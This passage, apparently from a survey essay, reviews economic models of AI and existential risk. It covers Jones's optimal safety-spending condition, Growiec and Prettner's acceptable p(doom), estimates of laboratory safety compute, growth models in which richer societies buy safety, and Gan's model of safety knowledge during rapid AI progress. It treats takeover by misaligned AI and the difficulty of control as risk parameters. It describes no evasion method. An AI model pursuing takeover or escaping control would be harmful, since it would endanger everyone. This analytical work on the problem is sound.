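The left side is the well-being people lose when they consume one dollar less. The right side is the reduction in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of the future it protects. If the right side is larger, the society should spend more on safety.

Jones rearranges the condition into a form that is easier to fill with numbers:

s/(1 − s) = η · δ · v.

The share of income spent on safety is s, and η is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The last term, v, is the value of remaining life divided by a year's consumption. If a life is valued at $10 million and a year's consumption is $56,000, v is about 180. Jones takes 0.01 as a cautious value for η, which means that doubling the safety budget would lower a 1 percent risk only to about 0.993 percent. Multiplying η, the 1 percent risk and v gives 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8 percent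 of income.

Because the risk depends on total spending, money spent in one year still protects in the next. This protection lasts only until the end of the period, because the model includes no danger after that moment.

### From spending to risk

To go beyond rough numbers, Jones needs a curve for δ(x). In slightly altered notation it is

δ(x) = δ₀ · [(1 − m) + m · e^(−ax)],

where δ₀ is the risk with no safety spending, m is the share of that risk that money can remove, and a measures how effective the money is. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 percent and m is one half, so even infinite spending leaves a risk of 0.5 percent. Jones sets a by asking how much of the removable risk would disappear if the whole of GDP went to safety for one year. The baseline answer is half, which brings the total risk from 1 percent to 0.75.

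The model also assumes a ten-year period, a discount rate of about 1 percent a year, and rapidly diminishing gains in well-being from extra consumption. The optimum is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP on safety every year for ten years. The table gives Jones's results when one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Share of GDP spent each year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
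| Initial risk 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk instead of 50% | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk instead of 50% | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Life worth $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Danger comes after 5 years instead of 10 | 16.9% | 0.78% |
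| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Halving the risk has the same effect on optimal spending as halving the value of life, because only their product enters the condition. Optimal spending is highest when safety spending is moderately effective. If spending barely reduces the risk, not much of it is worthwhile, and if it is very effective, a small amount achieves most of the benefit.

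Because all these inputs are uncertain, Jones also solves the model 10 million times with random values. The initial risk ranges from 0 to 2 percent, the share of that risk that can be removed from 0 to 100 percent, the value of life from $5 million to $15 million, and the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate from 0 to 99 percent. Optimal spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP. It is at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. When the initial risk can be as high as 10 percent, the average rises to 20.7 percent of GDP and the share of runs with zero spending falls to 13 percent.

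A society should spend nothing on safety if even the first dollar brings less than a dollar of benefit. Jones tests for this approximately by multiplying three numbers: the share of removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates, the length of the period in years, and the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. If the product is below 1, the society should spend nothing. In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If safety spending were one-fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and optimal spending would be zero.

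### The return on the first dollar

The factor of ten in that test should not be there. The first dollar removes the same amount of risk whether the danger is five years away or twenty, so the length of the period should not multiply its return. The factor appears because the March 2025 version of the paper measures spending as a share of ten years' income but values life in single years of consumption, which makes benefits look ten times too large relative to costs.

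A check in dollars leads to the same conclusion. Jones repeats in slides from August 2025 that spending a year's GDP on safety would cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 a person, but it would cost each person $85,000. With consistent units, the first dollar of safety spending in the baseline returns about 42 cents, and the best amount to spend is zero. The same would be true in well over half of the simulated runs with risks of up to 2 percent.

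The argument for spending a lot still holds, but it now requires a higher estimate of the risk. For a ten-year period, the shares in the table are correct for risks ten times as large as those stated. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent should want to spend 15.8 percent of GDP, and someone who puts it at 5 percent should want to spend 8.3 percent. These risk estimates are in line with a survey Jones cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Spread over ten years, the 1.8 percent of income from the cautious calculation becomes 0.18 percent a year, which is still more than $50 billion a year for the United States.

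The result then depends on how effective the spending is, which is the model's least supported input. Jones writes on one of the slides, "Incomplete so far: how effective is mitigation?" Gan's complaint that nobody has measured the effect of safety research on the hazard fully applies here. The model's framing of the question is also awkward, because no one proposes to spend all of GDP on AI safety. The practical question is what the first few billion dollars would do, and Jones assumes the answer by using a curve that is almost a straight line at low levels of spending. On that curve, the first $100 billion buys hardly more protection per dollar than the tenth $100 billion. Research may not follow this pattern at all, since a small field with obvious experiments still to run could have very high returns at first and poor ones later.

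It is more useful to ask how much the money would have to reduce the risk. Jones suggests that it would be easy to justify spending a third of 1 percent of US GDP, or about $100 billion, which is roughly $290 for each American. At $10 million a life, this spending is worthwhile if it lowers everyone's chance of death by at least 0.003 percentage points, for example from 1 percent to 0.997 percent. The baseline curve gives a reduction of only about 0.001 points, which is too small, but a programme that removed one hundredth of the 1 percent risk would achieve about three times the reduction needed. This argument doesn't need a curve or an estimate of what spending a year's GDP would do, but it does depend on a judgment that $100 billion could remove at least one three-hundredth of the risk. Few people who take the danger seriously would think that too much to hope for.

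### Valuing futures without a price for safety

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, study the stakes in more detail but leave out the link between spending and risk. They suppose that transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people, takes over the main decisions in the economy. If its goals fit human welfare and stay that way, consumption grows by about 30 percent a year. If not, humanity dies out, at once or later. Without an AI takeover, growth continues at 1.75 percent a year.

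They first ask how large a risk of immediate extinction a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would accept for the sake of faster growth. If p is the chance of extinction, the planner is indifferent when

W₀ = (1 − p) · W_A,

where W₀ is total discounted welfare without the takeover and W_A is welfare with a well-behaved AI. The answer depends enormously on risk aversion, written γ here, which also measures how fast additional consumption loses its value. With a discount rate of 3 percent, the highest acceptable risk is 45 percent at γ = 1 and 0.28 percent at γ = 1.5, the value that Growiec and Prettner consider realistic.

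The drop is so steep because well-being has an upper limit once γ is above 1, and their planner starts very close to it. Their results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times the level at which life would be worth nothing, which they call subsistence. At γ = 1.5, that puts well-being at 99.5 percent of its maximum. Growth can add at most the remaining half a percent, while extinction would reduce well-being to zero. If today's consumption were 47 times subsistence, which is easier to believe, the same formulas would give quite different answers.

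| Risk aversion γ | Highest acceptable risk in Growiec and Prettner | Same formulas, with consumption at 47 times subsistence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | any risk short of certainty | any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1.2% |

The planner also gains only consumption from AI. In an earlier thought experiment that Jones recalls in the slides, even a quite risk-averse society would accept a 25 percent chance of extinction if AI also halved death rates, because people would be exchanging one risk of dying for another. The very low tolerance for risk in Growiec and Prettner's preferred case is therefore sensitive to the model's assumptions.

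Their second question, which is closer to Jones's, is how much consumption the planner would give up to remove the risk altogether if nobody can stop AI development. At γ = 1, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. To avoid a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction and another 1 percent chance fifty years later, the planner would give up about a quarter of consumption. These shares are far larger than Jones's because they include the value of explosive growth through all later centuries, whereas Jones counts only the remaining lives of people alive today.

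Growiec and Prettner conclude from figures like these that underinvestment in safety research is "colossal". Their calculations support only the narrower claim that a solution would be worth a colossal amount. If a billion dollars were enough to remove a 10 percent risk, society should spend only that. If no amount of research could reduce the risk, society should spend nothing on research and perhaps try harder to stop the technology. Willingness to pay is 87.5 percent of consumption in both cases, so it does not measure the return to safety research.

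Growiec and Prettner also account for when the harm occurs. Jones has a single danger at the end of the period, while they also value risks that arrive decades after a takeover or grow with the economy. At γ = 1.5, for instance, their planner would accept an AI that was certain to cause extinction if extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. But the payments are still a constant share of consumption, and nothing they buy accumulates.

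### What laboratories and funders spend now

No laboratory publishes a full account of its safety spending. According to The Indian Express's *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic's draft prospectus gave no figure for safety research and described the returns on it as unclear. The best public figure is still Soni's report that 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute went to safety during one week in July.

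That share allows a rough estimate in dollars. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses were $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. From the company's accounts, Gan estimates that serving paying customers took no more than 27 to 38 percent of compute spending. If all the rest went to AI research, and if the July week was typical, safety research used $330 million to $390 million worth of compute in six months, or $650 million to $800 million at an annual rate. The estimate is too high if some of the remaining compute had other internal uses. But it also leaves out salaries, which matter because some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power, as Anthropic notes in Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

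OpenAI's figures are harder to compare. In 2023 it pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured so far, over four years, to the alignment of superintelligent systems. If a company's compute doubles every six months, 20 percent of today's stock is little more than 1 percent of its stock two years from now. The 20 percent figure in the news in August 2026 is a different measure. According to Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación*, it was the extra compute OpenAI needed to monitor its models, as a proportion of the compute those models were using, and not a share of the company's chips or budget. Both companies are well below the one third of AI research budgets that, as Gan notes, Bengio and colleagues recommended for safety and ethical use in 2024.

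Grants for independent researchers are smaller still. The UK AI Security Institute created one of the largest funds of this kind, the Alignment Project, which had a little over £27 million in February, including $7.5 million from OpenAI, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. By comparison, Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year.

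Jones's $100 billion is more than a hundred times the estimate for Anthropic and about 3,000 times the size of the Alignment Project. If ten other companies each spent as much on safety compute as Anthropic, the total would still be less than a tenth of Jones's sum. Most of the objections to the models are too small to close this gap. Even with the value of life halved, the risk cut to a fifth and the units corrected, the break-even test justifies $100 billion if the money removes about 3 percent of the danger. The best defence of one-period models is that their conclusion holds after such corrections. They rest on a few openly stated assumptions, so critics can find a mistake and see how much of the conclusion depends on it. They also start from values that governments already use for roads and clean air, and require no special theory about the distant future.

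One-period models cannot be used to decide when to spend the money. In Jones's model, x covers both research, whose results can last for years, and monitoring of the kind OpenAI has introduced, which works only while somebody pays to run it. A government with $100 billion could buy monitoring in the year of greatest danger, fund research immediately, or fund research later, when there are stronger AI models to study. All three plans have the same x and therefore the same δ(x).

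## Growth models in which richer societies buy more safety

In growth models, income rises over time and society chooses its safety spending at every date. Those about catastrophe mostly rely on the observation that as people grow richer, an extra dollar of consumption adds less to their well-being, while an extra year of life becomes worth more to them. A rich society should therefore give up a larger share of its income for safety than a poor one. If this effect is strong enough, growth first creates dangers and later provides the money to remove them. Some economists conclude that people who fear a catastrophe should often want technology to advance faster.

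### Ideas that save lives

In *Life and Growth*, Jones (2016) asked how growth theory changes when new ideas can save or end lives as well as raise consumption. The paper's simpler model treats research as Russian roulette. Nearly every idea is beneficial, but each carries a tiny chance of an enormous loss of life, and society has to decide whether to continue research.

The decision depends on how much consumption people would give up for one more year of life. If u(c) is the well-being from a year's consumption c, and u′(c) is the gain from one more unit of consumption, a year of life is worth u(c)/(u′(c) · c) years of consumption. The table gives this ratio for the standard utility function u(c) = (c^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), which becomes log c at γ = 1. Consumption is again in multiples of subsistence.

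| Consumption | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2 | 3 |
| 9 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 4 | 8 |
| 36 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 10 | 35 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 4.6 | 18 | 99 |

Suppose that each 1 percent rise in consumption carries a 0.1 percent chance of killing everyone. Society gains 1 percent of its consumption in every later year but risks 0.1 percent of all later life, so it should stop growing once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. At γ = 1.5, this happens when consumption reaches 36 times subsistence, and at γ = 1, when it reaches about 22,000 times subsistence. At γ = 0.5, it never happens, because a year of life is always worth less than two years' consumption.

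In the paper's richer model, researchers can also work on ideas that save lives, such as vaccines, surgical techniques and safer highways. When γ is high, the value of life rises faster than consumption. Ideas that lower mortality then become more valuable relative to ideas that improve consumer products, so researchers move to life-saving work. Consumption grows more slowly than it could because people prefer the extra safety.

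### A hazard that grows with the economy

The deaths in Jones's richer model strike individuals, and consumption does not cause them. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, adapted the model to man-made catastrophes that would end civilisation. The hazard rate, which this literature writes as δ, is

δ = δ̄ · C^ε · H^(−β).

C is total consumption, δ̄ is a constant, and H is the total output of safety goods, which range from laboratory protection to arms treaties. Aschenbrenner uses totals instead of amounts per person because the danger of a nuclear winter, for example, depends on the total number of warheads rather than the number per person.

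If C and H both grow by G percent a year, the hazard rate grows by (ε − β) · G percent. It falls only if β exceeds ε, meaning that a 1 percent increase in safety output lowers the hazard by more than a 1 percent increase in consumption raises it. With ε = 0.4 and β = 0.3, doubling both C and H raises the hazard by 7 percent. When ε exceeds β, a society that always spent the same share of its income on safety would become steadily less safe, and catastrophe would eventually be certain. Aschenbrenner thinks ε is probably larger than β, because both the danger and the share of output spent on safety seem to have risen over the past century, but found no good data on either.

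Safety then needs a growing share of resources. In Jones's model, researchers move steadily to life-saving work only if γ is well above 1, because progress leaves fewer deaths to prevent. In Aschenbrenner's model, growth keeps adding to the hazard when ε is above β, and the best policy eventually moves nearly all workers and scientists to safety whatever γ is. If γ is 1 or less, they move too slowly, so the hazard rate levels off above zero and civilisation cannot survive indefinitely. If γ is above 1, the hazard rate falls toward zero fast enough to give civilisation a chance of surviving indefinitely.

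No policy can prevent catastrophe if safety research is too hard. If the population grows by n percent a year, the resulting growth in the economy adds (ε − β) · n to the growth rate of the hazard. A larger population also produces more ideas. Let k be the percentage by which output per person eventually rises when the population grows by 1 percent. Even if almost everyone worked on safety, their progress would lower the hazard's growth rate by only β · k · n, so catastrophe is inevitable when (ε − β)/β is greater than k. In the research equation, k is proportional to λ/(1 − φ), and Aschenbrenner cites estimates of k for the whole economy between 0.5 and 2. If k is 0.5 and ε is 0.75, catastrophe is inevitable for any β below 0.5.

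Aschenbrenner's simulation uses the milder values of 0.4 and 0.3, with γ = 1.5 and a present hazard of 0.1 percent a year. The hazard keeps rising for centuries and then declines. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve and have long used it to describe pollution, which often rises as a country industrialises and falls once its people are rich enough to care about clean air. The probability of surviving from now on is 19.3 percent. If the population grows by 2 percent a year instead of 1 percent for thirty years, that probability rises to 20.8 percent, because people get richer and move to safety work sooner, although the hazard is higher for hundreds of years. The gain requires a lasting increase in output. A forty-year boom followed by forty years without population growth lowers the chance of survival by 0.17 percentage points.

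### Moving faster along a fixed path

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, rebuilt the argument from a starting point that involves no economics. Let A be the level of technology, which rises over time, and let the hazard rate δ(A) depend only on that level. Since technology passes through each level once, one can add up the cumulative hazard level by level instead of year by year. Writing it as X, because H now stands for safety output, gives

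X = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A) · 1/(dA/dt) dA.

The term 1/(dA/dt) is the time that society spends on each unit of progress. Doubling the speed of progress halves this time at every level, and so halves the hazard that accumulates at that level.

Suppose a society faces a hazard of 0.1 percent a year for 40 years and 0.5 percent a year for the next 60, and then reaches a technology that makes it practically safe. Its cumulative hazard is 0.34, so its chance of survival is 71 percent. If it moved through both stages twice as fast, the cumulative hazard would be 0.17 and the chance of survival 84 percent. The hazard would rise fivefold in year 20 instead of year 40, and people living then could easily conclude that speed had made their world more dangerous. If the society stopped at the first stage, it would avoid the higher hazard, but its cumulative hazard would reach 0.34 after 340 years and keep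 growing, and the probability of catastrophe would approach certainty.

This argument works only if advanced technology eventually becomes safe. If the hazard stays above some positive minimum forever, catastrophe is certain at any speed. In some intermediate cases, a permanent change of speed makes survival possible. With a hazard of 1/A, for example, cumulative hazard grows without limit if A rises by a constant amount each year, but it is finite if A rises by a constant percentage.

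### A planner who trades consumption for safety

The philosopher David Thorstad has pointed out that people who expect danger to peak and then pass seldom give strong reasons for this belief. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find a reason in the wealth effect. Their society could consume A but chooses to consume only a fraction x of it:

C = A · x,  δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β.

Society gives up the rest by spending on safety or by forbidding dangerous products. α is positive, so technology raises the hazard at any given x. β is greater than 1, so each further sacrifice of consumption adds less safety than the one before. With C held constant, the hazard is proportional to A^(α−β). Because β is also greater than α, a society can become safer by keeping its consumption level and putting all further progress into safety. If β were no greater than α, only falling consumption could lower the hazard.

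A planner chooses x at each date to maximise well-being over time, discounting the future. Suppose the planner raises x by 1 percent. Consumption also rises by 1 percent, which adds 1 percent of C · u′(C) to well-being. The hazard rate rises by β percent, which costs β percent of δ · V, where V is the value of survival, or the discounted well-being that people can expect if no catastrophe happens now. At the best x below 1, gain and cost are equal, so

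δ = C · u′(C)/(β · V).

Jones's one-period model of AI safety spending balances the same two things, but here both change as the economy grows.

At first, consumption is so valuable that the planner gives up none of it, and the hazard grows α times as fast as technology. At some date the gain from more consumption falls below the harm from the added risk, and from then on the planner keeps to the condition. With the standard utility function, C · u′(C) equals C^(1−γ). When γ is above 1, well-being has a ceiling and so does V, so the hazard rate eventually falls in proportion to C^(1−γ). At γ = 1.5, it halves each time consumption quadruples.

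Survival has a positive probability exactly when γ is greater than 1. When γ = 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t, too slowly for cumulative hazard to be finite, and when γ is below 1, the hazard rate settles at a constant level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a case with γ = 1.5, α = 1, β = 2 and technology growth of 2 percent a year. The first year corresponds to 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers became possible, and the hazard rate is now about 0.1 percent a year. It peaks about 25 years from now, much earlier than in the 2019 simulation, and the chance of survival from today is 65 percent. A sudden jump of ten years' progress would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points, because society would skip ten years with a hazard of roughly 0.1 percent each.

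A century after the peak in this simulation, the model's formulas imply that the planner gives up about 70 percent of what the economy could provide in order to improve safety, yet the hazard has fallen only from about 0.18 to 0.11 percent a year. Consumption has still doubled, because technology has become more than seven times as productive. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the prediction that societies increasingly put safety before growth seems consistent with the data, but nobody has seen a society give up this much for so long.

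Faster expected growth also makes survival more valuable, so the planner accepts less risk today, before anyone has become richer. If growth is too slow, there is no chance of survival. With the simulated values, even technology that grew with the fourth power of time would grow too slowly, because its percentage growth rate falls over time, which weakens the wealth effect.

### When protection arrives on a fixed calendar

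These results require that whatever protects society speeds up together with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which it does not. Let the hazard be δ = A · x, but let x follow the calendar instead of a planner's choice:

x = (1 + t)^(−2),  A = (1 + t)^k.

Protective institutions and tools improve independently of technology, which advances at a speed set by k. The hazard rate is (1 + t)^(k−2), and for k below 1 the cumulative hazard over all time is 1/(1 − k).

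| Speed of technology, k | Cumulative hazard | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no progress) | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 14% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 2% |
| 1 or more | infinite | none |

In this example, speed can only do harm, and a society that chose k = 1.5 instead of 0.5 would turn a small chance of survival into certain catastrophe. The opposite conclusions come from different assumptions about protection. Acceleration helps if wealth and general progress produce the protection, as in the planner's model. But if protection depends on slow work such as building international institutions, acceleration brings dangerous technology forward without the safeguards. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that speeding up vaccines while slowing the tools for engineering pathogens may reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down everything.

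### Transition risk and the safest speed

So far the danger has come from the existence of a technology. To represent transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard depend on the speed of progress as well:

δ = δ̄ · A^α · (dA/dt)^ζ · x^β.

With x constant, the hazard accumulated over a given advance is proportional to (dA/dt)^(ζ−1). If ζ = 1, as in Jones's roulette model, speed doesn't affect this hazard, because society takes the same gambles sooner. If ζ = 2, doubling the speed doubles the hazard for the same advance, perhaps because dangerous experiments are harder to control when they run side by side.

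The result changes considerably if a planner can adjust x. Once safety measures are in place, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's values. This is because one sacrifice can protect against several dangers at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases, for instance, costs the same whether one risky biology project is under way or ten, while the cost of protective equipment rises with the number of laboratories. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their formula exaggerates this saving, and they expect other plausible models to give different answers.

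Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth* (version dated 23 December), consider which growth rate minimises cumulative risk. They object that a growing literature studies the choice between consumption and risk in static settings where stagnation is perfectly safe. If a risky technology already exists, stagnation is also risky. The safest growth rate is then typically positive and may be high, and below that rate, faster growth increases consumption and reduces risk. They add, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that transition risk can make the safest rate finite, but that it stays positive as long as there is any state risk.

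The safest speed can be faster or slower than today's pace. Suppose that a year's worth of progress at today's pace carries a state hazard of 0.1 percent and a transition hazard of 0.025 percent, and that ζ = 2. At m times today's pace, the same progress carries a hazard of 0.1/m + 0.025 · m percent, which is lowest at m = 2, or double today's pace. If the transition hazard is 0.4 percent instead, the hazard is lowest at m = 0.5, or half today's pace. The result that the safest speed is positive therefore counts against permanent stagnation but not against a slower pace. The complaint about static settings also doesn't apply to Jones's one-period model of safety spending, because society can't choose how fast AI advances in that model.

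### The assumed hazard and utility functions

The hopeful conclusion depends on the exponents of formulas that nobody has been able to test. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply with a more general version that replaces their hazard formula with a few conditions. Cutting x by 1 percent must lower the hazard by at least as much as 1 percent more technology raises it, and safety effort must not have increasing returns at any given moment. Under these conditions, if γ is above 1 and survival is possible, faster progress makes survival more likely. But the conditions do not guarantee that survival is possible. The hazard function δ = A · x satisfies them, yet catastrophe is certain under a planner's best policy, even if technology grows steadily.

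Ruling out increasing returns simplifies the mathematics, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner also find it reasonable in itself. They also rely on an estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that $400 billion, well spent over a decade, would cut the probability of catastrophe in that decade from 1.85 percent to 1.75 percent or less. This implies a β of at least 87, far above the 2 in the simulation. Giving up 1 percent of consumption lowers the hazard by 2 percent if β is 2 and by 58 percent if β is 87. If the higher value is right, the planner's condition implies that the world should accept a hazard of only about 0.005 percent a year today, a twentieth of the 0.1 percent in the simulation. Either safety spending is much less effective than Shulman and Thornley believe, or actual policy is very far from the planner's.

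The utility function is also uncertain. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, infer from how much Americans pay to avoid deadly risks that the well-being of a lifetime may have risen more than fivefold since 1940. Under the usual utility functions, it only about doubled. If the larger figure is correct, the value of survival has grown faster than these models assume, and societies should buy safety sooner. However, the estimate is sensitive to the interest rate, and a rate 4 percentage points higher would turn the increase into a fall of more than half.

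### One planner or many rivals

In the rise-and-fall curve, risk falls after its peak because a planner understands the hazard and acts for all of humanity. The planner need not care much about distant generations, since risk falls even when the simulations discount the future by 2 percent a year. Aschenbrenner describes the result as the best that ideal institutions could achieve for an impatient public, but grants that safety from global catastrophe is a public good, which countries are unlikely to provide in the right amount.

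Suppose four equal countries each cause a quarter of the hazard and count only the harm to their own people. A country that raises its x by 1 percent gets all the extra consumption but adds only a quarter as much to the world's hazard as a single planner would. Each country therefore stops cutting back when the total hazard is four times what the planner would accept at the same consumption and value of survival. The hazard still falls as the countries grow richer, but at γ = 1.5 their consumption has to be sixteen times the planner's before they accept as little risk. Growing that much takes about 350 years at 0.8 percent a year, the long-run rate of consumption growth in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation.

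Rivalry does more damage than free-riding. A comment in the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argues that fear of conquest or competitive disadvantage can drive countries to develop dangerous technology however much they consume. One can add this motive to the planner's condition. Suppose that raising x by 1 percent also lowers a country's yearly chance of conquest by r/100, and that conquest would be as bad as a catastrophe. The condition becomes

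δ = C · u′(C)/(β · V) + r/β.

Wealth shrinks the first term but not the second, because a richer country has more to lose from both conquest and catastrophe. With r = 0.002 and β = 2, the hazard never falls below 0.1 percent a year, so catastrophe is certain eventually. Only an agreement or a change in military technology that lowered r would help.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply to such objections that, insofar as governments weigh consumption against safety or eventually will, growth brings their safety efforts forward. A policy failure would have to be severe and long-lasting to outweigh this benefit, and they call for research on such failures. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but a lasting arms race is such a failure. Growiec and Prettner are less optimistic about AI, because coordination may fail or an AI's goals may become fixed before a richer society buys more safety.

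### Centuries of growth and months of AI progress

Another comment in the same thread notes that people who worry about AI usually think in terms of 20 to 100 years, and that faster growth raises the hazard over the first hundred years of Aschenbrenner's simulation. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that concern for the short term can justify slowing technology. So someone who cares mostly about people alive today can accept the model and still prefer slower growth.

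The wealth effect is also too slow to keep up with AI progress in some forecasts. In the AI Futures Project scenario that Gan uses, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything in eighteen months. At 2 percent growth a year, consumption rises by 3 percent in that time. With γ = 1.5, this lowers the hazard a planner would accept by about 1.5 percent. Even if consumption grew 30 percent a year, the accepted hazard would fall by only about a fifth.

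A comment on *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* suggests that the hazard may be low today and peak at a high level later, in which case stagnation might be better than passing through the peak. Trammell and Aschenbrenner can answer that permanent stagnation ends in catastrophe if today's technology carries any hazard, but a pause need not be permanent. Take the society that faces a hazard of 0.1 percent a year now and 0.5 percent a year for 60 years later. A fifty-year pause adds 0.05 to its cumulative hazard. If safety research during the pause lowers the later hazard to 0.3 percent a year, the society avoids 0.12, for a net reduction of 0.07. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's x can't represent this gain, because sacrificing consumption reduces the hazard only while the sacrifice lasts. Aschenbrenner's original model does include safety ideas that accumulate, but the simulation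 follows them over centuries, and a laboratory that pauses for a year needs to know what it can learn in that year.

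## Safety knowledge as a stock built during rapid AI progress

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built a model on this scale of months. It follows one laboratory from automated software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts. At full speed, with the usual split of compute and no regulation, this takes 18 months. Gan uses the model to work out whether a regulator can limit both danger and delay, and who should give up compute for safety research.

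### The three equations

The first equation describes capability:

dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^ε.

F is an index of capability that rises from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end. K is the laboratory's total compute and x is the share that goes to capability research, so xK is the compute used for that research. The exponent ε plays the same role as λ in the research equation, and Gan sets it at 0.5. φ(F), which is a function here rather than an exponent, measures how much the current model helps with research, and Gan assumes that it rises tenfold over the period. Compute doubles every six months, so it grows eightfold over the period, which raises research speed by a factor of 2.8. Together, the two effects make progress 28 times as fast at the end as at the start. F takes 15 months to reach 0.5 and another three to reach 1.

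Safety knowledge grows according to

dS/dt = σ(F) · y(s).

Here s is the share of compute used for safety research, and σ(F) is the knowledge that a month of research adds when s is at its usual 5 percent. This safety productivity could change with capability, but in the baseline it is constant at 0.086 a month. The multiplier y(s) adjusts σ(F) for other shares and equals 1 at 5 percent.

The hazard rate is

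[h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S).

h(F) is the state risk of operating a model of capability F for a month. k(F) is the transition risk of each unit of capability gained, and multiplying it by the speed of progress turns it into a monthly figure. Safety knowledge lowers both in the same proportion. During a pause dF/dt is zero, so transition risk disappears. The state risk of the existing model continues and shrinks only as the laboratory learns.

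In the baseline, capability (F) compounds because existing capability speeds up its own growth, while safety knowledge (S) only accumulates because existing knowledge doesn't speed up further safety research. Growing compute also speeds up capability research but not safety research, which depends only on the share of compute it receives. If a laboratory's total compute grows eightfold in 18 months and it keeps 5 percent in safety research, it will use eight times as many chips for that research but learn no more per month than it did at the start.

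Without any safety knowledge, the hazard rate would rise about 1,200-fold over the 18 months, from 0.0047 to 5.6 a month. The laboratory adds 1.55 to S in that time, which divides the hazard rate by less than five. The rate therefore ends at 1.2 a month, which would mean a 70 percent chance of catastrophe if it held for one month. Three quarters of the cumulative hazard comes in the last three months.

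### Judgments, not measurements

The most important inputs, including the 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, come from *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project's proposals for regulation. The group offers its numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of AI progress and the difficulty of keeping AI under control. In its example, the chance of catastrophe falls to about 40 percent if independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it.

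Gan derives safety productivity from these two probabilities by treating the assessors' regime as a 12-month pause at the start. During the pause, the laboratory keeps its usual 5 percent in safety research and its compute does not grow. A 40 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.511. The pause accounts for only 0.018 of this, because the first model is not yet very dangerous. The remaining 0.493 is 0.356 times the original 1.386, so a year of learning has to multiply all later hazard by 0.356, which means reducing it by 8.3 percent each month.

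The 8.3 percent figure depends on this reading of the example, which is open to doubt. Under the assessors' regime, companies would also choose safer designs, pay for closer monitoring and withdraw models that misbehaved. If these measures produced part of the fall from 75 to 40 percent, a month of research is worth less than Gan's figure. Research would remove 5.8 percent of later hazard per month if the pause lowered the probability only to 50 percent, and 11 percent if it lowered the probability to 30 percent.

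None of these figures comes from an experiment. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, labels the inputs as source judgments, assumptions or fitted values, and warns that they describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 75 percent is also at the high end of current opinion, so Gan repeats the calculations with 25 percent, the probability Samotsvety Forecasting gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100. Safety productivity stays the same in this milder case because Gan assumes that the pause would still remove the same proportion of the hazard.

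### What more compute buys

The learning multiplier in the baseline is

y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5 · √(s/0.05).

This is the square-root rule described earlier. Its first term is the half of learning that needs no dedicated compute. The table shows how long the laboratory takes to halve the later hazard at different shares.

| Share of compute in safety research | Learning, relative to usual | Months to halve later hazard |
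|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 16.1 |
| 5% (usual) | 1.00 | 8.0 |
| 10% | 1.21 | 6.7 |
| 20% | 1.50 | 5.4 |
| 55% (all research compute) | 2.16 | 3.7 |
| 100% | 2.74 | 2.9 |

Moving all compute into safety research multiplies the compute for that research by 20 but learning by only 2.74. If all learning needed dedicated compute, with the same square-root returns, learning would rise by a factor of about 4.5. Either way, the laboratory can't make up for lost time by shifting compute to safety at the end. Even with all its compute on safety research, it needs three months for each halving, while at full speed the hazard rate rises from 0.05 to 1.2 a month in the last five months.

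### A ceiling and a deadline

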